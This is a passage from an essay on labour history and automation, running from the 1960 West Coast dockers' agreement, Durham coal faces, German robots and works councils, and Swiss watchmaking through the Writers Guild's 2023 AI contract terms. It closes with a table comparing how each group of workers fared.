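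Carlsson, who is hostile to the agreement, estimates that it saved the industry about $200 million by 1966, roughly seven times what the dockers' fund received. That estimate does not show that the union could have got more, because part of the saving came from equipment that employers had to buy, and a union that held out might have ended up like the stonecutters.

The union's more obvious mistake was underestimating the shipping container. Containers don't have to be packed at the docks, and in the late 1960s members of another union were packing them at stations just outside the port. In 1969 the ILWU won an agreement to bring the work back to the docks or nearby. But the dockers had given up their income guarantee just before they were likely to need it. The union's membership was already falling by then, and went from 14,490 at the start of 1960 to 12,277 at the start of 1971. Hours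 worked fell by about 17 per cent over the decade.

Dockers also lost discretion over their work. Sling loads grew, and dockers nicknamed them "Bridges loads" after the union's president, Harry Bridges. Men who handled sacks found the work harder. Employers also began to keep "steady men" on the new container cranes instead of taking whoever was next in turn from the hiring hall. This divided the dockers into those with a permanent place on the best machines and those without. The practice was a main issue in the strike of 1971–72, the longest in the coast's history, but the strike did not end it.

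The agreement served its full members well on security and pay. They also kept a real voice, because the union and employers ran the fund jointly and took disputes to an arbitrator. But the union had sold much of its members' control over the work, and there were fewer jobs for later generations.

American railways reduced jobs more slowly, through attrition, keeping existing workers but not replacing those who left, retired or died. A 1965 agreement covering nearly 300,000 railway employees capped such reductions at 6 per cent of jobs a year. At that rate, around half of the jobs could disappear within ten years without any dismissals. Attrition protects existing workers but does not stop their occupation from shrinking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that it suited the railways because their workforce was old and their pensions relatively generous. Attrition would take much longer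 in an industry with a young workforce.

### One machine, several possible jobs

The dockers and railway workers bargained over what they would get in exchange for accepting a new way of working. They had less influence over how the jobs were designed, though the same equipment often allows jobs to be designed in different ways.

The best-known evidence comes from coal mines in Durham, in the north of England. In longwall mining, miners work along a single coal face about a hundred metres or more long. One shift cuts under the coal, another loads it onto a conveyor, and another moves the conveyor and supports the roof. In the 1950s, Eric Trist and colleagues from the Tavistock Institute, a London research centre, compared two faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits. The equipment was similar, but the miners had divided the work differently.

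On the conventional face, each miner had one task with its own rate of pay, and managers coordinated the shifts. A shift that fell behind left its mess to the next, which had no duty to clear it up. On the face the researchers called composite, miners learned several tasks and each shift carried on from where the last one had stopped. McLennan, in *British Coal Industries*, adds that the composite team shared one pay note, so nobody lost money by helping with another task.

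| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks per miner, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Output as a share of the face's potential | 78% | 95% |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Absence without a stated reason | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Absence through accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |

The composite miners produced over a fifth more coal relative to what the face could yield, and they were absent less than half as often. But the comparison covered only two faces, and miners were not assigned to them at random. Teams of this kind often chose their own members, which may have excluded unreliable or unwell miners. The comparison shows that the machinery did not require the narrower jobs, though the benefit elsewhere could be much larger or smaller.

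Mine managers later tried to weaken this autonomy with new payment systems and machines. Yet Allsop and Wray conclude in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* that it survived until full automation arrived together with surveillance systems that let managers see how the miners worked. Much of the miners' discretion had therefore depended on nobody being able to watch them underground. Office workers whose AI tools record every step lack this protection.

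Manufacturers faced a similar choice with machine tools. The numerical control that Braverman criticised had an early rival called record-playback, which the historian David Noble describes in *Forces of Production* (1984). A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated, so the program would still have depended on the machinist's skill. Manufacturers largely dropped the idea. Noble argues that managers' wish for control was an important reason, but record-playback was also less suited to the complicated shapes the US Air Force wanted.

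When one American car company used numerical control, managers assigned the programming to production engineers, but the union claimed it for the toolmakers. Killingsworth (1962), in *Industrial Relations and Automation*, reports that the arbitrator sided with the union. Programming required working out distances, locations and angles, as toolmakers had always done, so the company could not exclude them entirely. In a rubber plant, another arbitrator let a supervisor take over the controls of an automated mixing machine, because supervisors there had long pushed the buttons on similar equipment. Both arbitrators based their rulings on who had done such work in the past, so workers who claim a new task early may find it easier to keep.

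An aircraft company assigned skilled tradesmen to watch its tape-controlled machines at their old rates of pay, though many of its executives were sure the work did not need their skill. The tradesmen also kept their title, but they practiced little of their craft.

By the late 1970s, machine tools had their own small computers, so an operator could write or correct a program at the machine. Arndt Sorge, Malcolm Warner and their colleagues compared matched factories in Britain and West Germany in *Microelectronics and Manpower in Manufacturing* (1983). German firms more often let skilled machinists do some of the programming, while British firms more often kept it in a separate planning department. The researchers found that the technology had no single effect on skill, and they traced the difference between the countries partly to training. German technicians and foremen had often begun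 as apprentices on the shop floor, so planners and machinists knew each other's work.

Size mattered as well as nationality. In both countries, small factories and those that made parts in small batches tended to leave more programming to the operator. Maryellen Kelley similarly found, in a large survey of American plants published in 1990, that machinists were more likely to write programs in small plants with simple hierarchies. The German training system therefore probably made skilled jobs more likely, but many employers elsewhere created such jobs because it was convenient.

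### Robots, works councils and redundancy in Germany and Sweden

Case studies can show that good outcomes are possible, but rarely how common they are. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues studied the whole German labour market in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021). Robots reduced employment in manufacturing, but new jobs in services offset the loss. Factory workers in industries that installed more robots became more likely to stay with their employer, because many moved to new tasks in the same plant. By several measures, the new jobs were better than the old ones.

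Young people bore most of the adjustment. Across Germany, factories reduced their workforces mainly through attrition, hiring fewer new workers, and more young people chose university over vocational training. As a result, fewer entered the trades that their parents' generation had kept. It is hard to say whether they were worse off, since a degree may lead to a better career than the factory would have.

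In the United States, by contrast, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that areas more exposed to robots lost jobs and wages. Dauth and colleagues' main results cannot show whether Germany's unions and works councils explain the difference, because German industries differ more in robot use than in labour law. Germany also makes many of the world's robots and had strong export industries in the period, which could also explain the difference.

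Employees of a German workplace can elect a works council to represent them, separately from any union. The council has legal rights to information and consultation, and the employer needs its consent on some questions. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes (2019) found that workplaces with a council had somewhat less digital equipment than similar ones without. Where many employees did physically demanding work, however, workplaces with a council had more, perhaps because the councils wanted machines that would reduce the physical strain.

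Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found that European workplaces with employee representation were more likely to use robots and other advanced technology. The two studies use different measures and cover different countries, so their results do not flatly contradict each other. Neither study assigned councils at random. Together they make it hard to argue that employee representation generally stops automation, and they suggest that employees use it selectively.

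Sweden puts less effort into keeping people in a particular job. Unions and employers jointly run non-profit job security councils, which employers fund through a small payroll charge. When a company makes people redundant, a council adviser starts helping them during their notice period. The help includes career advice, contacts with employers and sometimes retraining. The council for private-sector white-collar workers dates from 1974, and blue-collar workers got a similar one thirty years later.

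A 2015 review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development found that more than 85 per cent of displaced Swedish workers had a new job within a year, a high share by international standards. That figure covers the whole labour market and doesn't measure the councils' contribution. In her doctoral research at Uppsala University, Josefine Andersson compared blue-collar workers just above and just below the length of service that qualified them for help. She found that eligibility had no clear effect on their chance of unemployment, time unemployed or income, though eligible workers' next jobs lasted longer.

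Andersson's results apply to people with short service in mass layoffs, and a 50-year-old typesetter might gain more from an adviser. Still, the Swedish system mainly helps people stay in the labour market. By its standard, a translator who becomes a competent administrator within six months is a success, despite losing their occupational identity.

### Swiss watchmaking

Some crafts recover without keeping most of their workers. Swiss watchmakers had built their reputation on accuracy, but Seiko launched a quartz wristwatch in 1969, and quartz watches soon became cheaper and more accurate than mechanical ones. Employment in the Swiss watch industry fell from about 90,000 in 1970 to just over 30,000 in the mid-1980s.

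Ryan Raffaelli's *Technology Reemergence* (2019) describes how Swiss mechanical watchmaking recovered. In the early 1980s collectors began to bid for old mechanical watches, and a few entrepreneurs saw that buyers might value them for more than telling the time. Blancpain advertised that it had never made a quartz watch and never would. Other firms began to present their watches as works of craftsmanship and heritage, and invited customers to see watchmakers at work. Mechanical watches eventually accounted for most of the value of Swiss watch exports, and employment in the industry recovered to around 60,000.

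Customers returned to mechanical watches because watch companies gave them a new reason to care who made a watch and how, not because of the watches' old merits. This made watchmaking more like chess, where people care who is playing, than like software, where they care mainly about the result. Some institutions helped, since enough watchmakers and schools had survived to train a new generation, and the law restricts the label "Swiss made". The Swatch, a cheap quartz watch launched in 1983, also earned money that helped keep the largest Swiss watch group in business.

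Unlike most successors of the dockers and bottle blowers, newcomers to watchmaking got a trade worth entering. But most of the people who had lost their jobs in the 1970s did not benefit. Many had been semi-skilled assemblers, often women, and the revival favoured expensive watches that need fewer, more highly trained workers. The model also depends on buyers who can display what they have paid for. A collector can show friends a hand-finished movement, but few people would pay extra for an instruction manual because a person translated it.

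### Rules for AI

The Writers Guild of America, which represents screenwriters, won the best-known contract terms on AI after a 148-day strike in 2023. Under the contract, studios cannot treat AI-generated text as a writer's work or require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers if any material they give them was generated by AI. Writers may choose to use AI if the company agrees.

The terms matter because screenwriters' pay and credit depend on who wrote the first version. Rewriting someone else's script pays less than writing an original one. Without the contract, a studio could generate a poor draft, hire a writer to fix it and pay the lower rate, which is close to what the translation agencies did to Čermoch. The guild's contract stops studios from doing this because the AI's draft does not count as an earlier script and so cannot reduce the writer's credit or fee.

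The Writers Guild's 2023 contract could not make studios commission more scripts. The guild counted 42 per cent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the season before, mainly because of the strike and the end of the streaming boom. The contract also ran only until May 2026, and a union has to win such terms again at each renewal.

Dockers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts have gone back to obstruction, with more success than the stonecutters. After a three-day strike in October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association won a contract that runs to 2030. It raises wages by about 62 per cent over six years, keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and requires extra jobs with some new equipment. The ban has held partly because a port cannot move to a non-union town, as a stone yard could. On the Pacific coast, the employers' Pacific Maritime Association (2019) wrote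 that more recent contracts with the ILWU had allowed automation, and presented this as a continuation of the 1960 agreement.

Other unions have accepted automation in return for time to adjust. Parker (2022), in *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation*, describes how dockers in Rotterdam accepted it in 2016 in return for job guarantees into 2020. In 2018, the Culinary Workers Union in Las Vegas, which represents casino staff such as cooks, bartenders and housekeepers, settled for retraining and advance notice of new technology after its members had authorized a strike. Notice costs an employer little, but it lets workers claim tasks or plan a move to other work before the technology arrives.

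German law gives works councils rights over AI, so they do not have to strike for them. Since 2021, employers have had to inform the council in good time about plans to use AI. If the council needs to assess an AI system, the law treats an outside expert as necessary, so the council does not have to argue over whether the employer must pay for one. Employers also need the council's consent for guidelines on hiring or dismissal, even if AI draws them up, and for technical systems that can monitor employees.

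German law gives works councils more say over surveillance and compensation than over the content of skilled work. In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court refused to let a works council block the use of ChatGPT at a company where employees used private accounts. The employer could not see what they typed, so the court found no monitoring for the council to decide on. A council also cannot simply veto a decision to replace people with AI, but it can usually insist on a compensation plan when the change seriously harms much of the workforce.

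### Outsiders, delay and bargaining power

The first objection to all these protections is that they leave people out. Dockers without full registration had no share in the 1960 fund, and young Germans found fewer factory jobs. Estlund (2018) adds in *What Should We Do After Work?* that many protections raise the cost of employing people and so make machines more attractive. Suppose an employee costs $40 an hour, of which $8 pays for benefits, and a machine can do the job for $36. The firm buys the machine. If taxes paid for $6 of the benefits instead, the employee would cost the firm $34 and keep the job.

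Estlund therefore proposes to fund benefits outside the payroll where possible and extend them to people without steady jobs. This would help with health insurance or pensions, but less with discretion or voice, which depend on how an employer organises the work. The benefits would also still need a source of tax revenue.

Institutions can protect a skilled occupation and still let newcomers in. In New York in 1967, a union and the city's hospitals began to train low-paid nurse's aides as practical nurses. For 14 months the aides spent half the week at work and half in class, with training allowances that kept their income about the same. Over 400 graduated, and 91 per cent of those who had enrolled passed the licensing exam. Practical nurses still needed a licence, but the programme gave people without much schooling a way to earn one. However, nurses were scarce then, and a union has less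 reason to train competitors when its own members are short of work.

Protection can also delay benefits for everyone else, such as cheaper goods or safer work. Barnett was sure that the stonecutters had slowed the planer's adoption, but he thought they had wasted the delay because they did nothing to prepare. A delay is easier to defend if workers use it to retrain or reach retirement. The 1960 dockers' agreement instead sped up mechanization, because the union accepted money to cooperate with machines it had resisted for years.

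The strongest objection is that protection lasts only while employers need the skill. The bottle blowers' case supports this, since their union was as strong as the printers' but had nothing to offer the owner of an automatic machine. Automation can also weaken strikes. Killingsworth observed in 1962 that telephone, gas and electricity companies could already keep essential services running with supervisors alone. When small computers took over the navigator's job on some airlines, the navigators' union could bargain only over severance pay.

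The navigators' settlement was generous, though, and the dockers kept receiving retirement money after employers needed fewer of them. Workers can turn a temporary advantage into lasting security if they bargain before the advantage is gone. Discretion over their work is much harder to preserve this way, because an employer can promise to pay for skill it no longer needs but has little reason to organise production around it. Existing workers also cannot easily secure a good trade for people who have not yet entered it. The dockers' leaders misjudged containerisation even though they had several years to watch mechanisation coming, and AI makes the timing harder to judge.

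The table applies the test to the main cases. A dash means there is too little evidence to judge, and several other entries rest on only one or two studies.

| Case | Security | Pay | Discretion | Voice | Title | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stonecutters, 1900–1910 | About half lost the trade | Nearly kept pace | – | Strong, but spent on obstruction | Kept by those who stayed | Fewer places |
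| US bottle blowers, 1907–1924 | Most lost the trade | Fell far behind | – | Weakened | Kept by a few | Hardly any trade left |
| West Coast dockers, 1960–1971 | Strong for full members | Rose | Fell | Strong | Kept | Fewer places |
| Durham composite coal faces, 1950s | – | Shared equally | High | High within the team | Kept | Broad training |
| West German machinists, about 1980 | – | – | Often included programming | – | Kept | Good apprenticeships |
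| German factory workers and robots, 1994–2014 | Strong | Mixed | New and often better tasks | Strong where councils exist | Often changed | Fewer factory jobs |
| Redundant Swedish workers | Job lost, help to find another | No clear effect | – | Unions help run the councils | Often lost | Open |
| Swiss watchmakers since 1970 | About two thirds of jobs lost at first | – | High in luxury workshops | – | Regained its lustre | A good trade for fewer people |
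| US screenwriters, 2023 contract | No guarantee of work | Fees protected from AI drafts | May refuse to use AI | Strong | Protected | Fewer openings |
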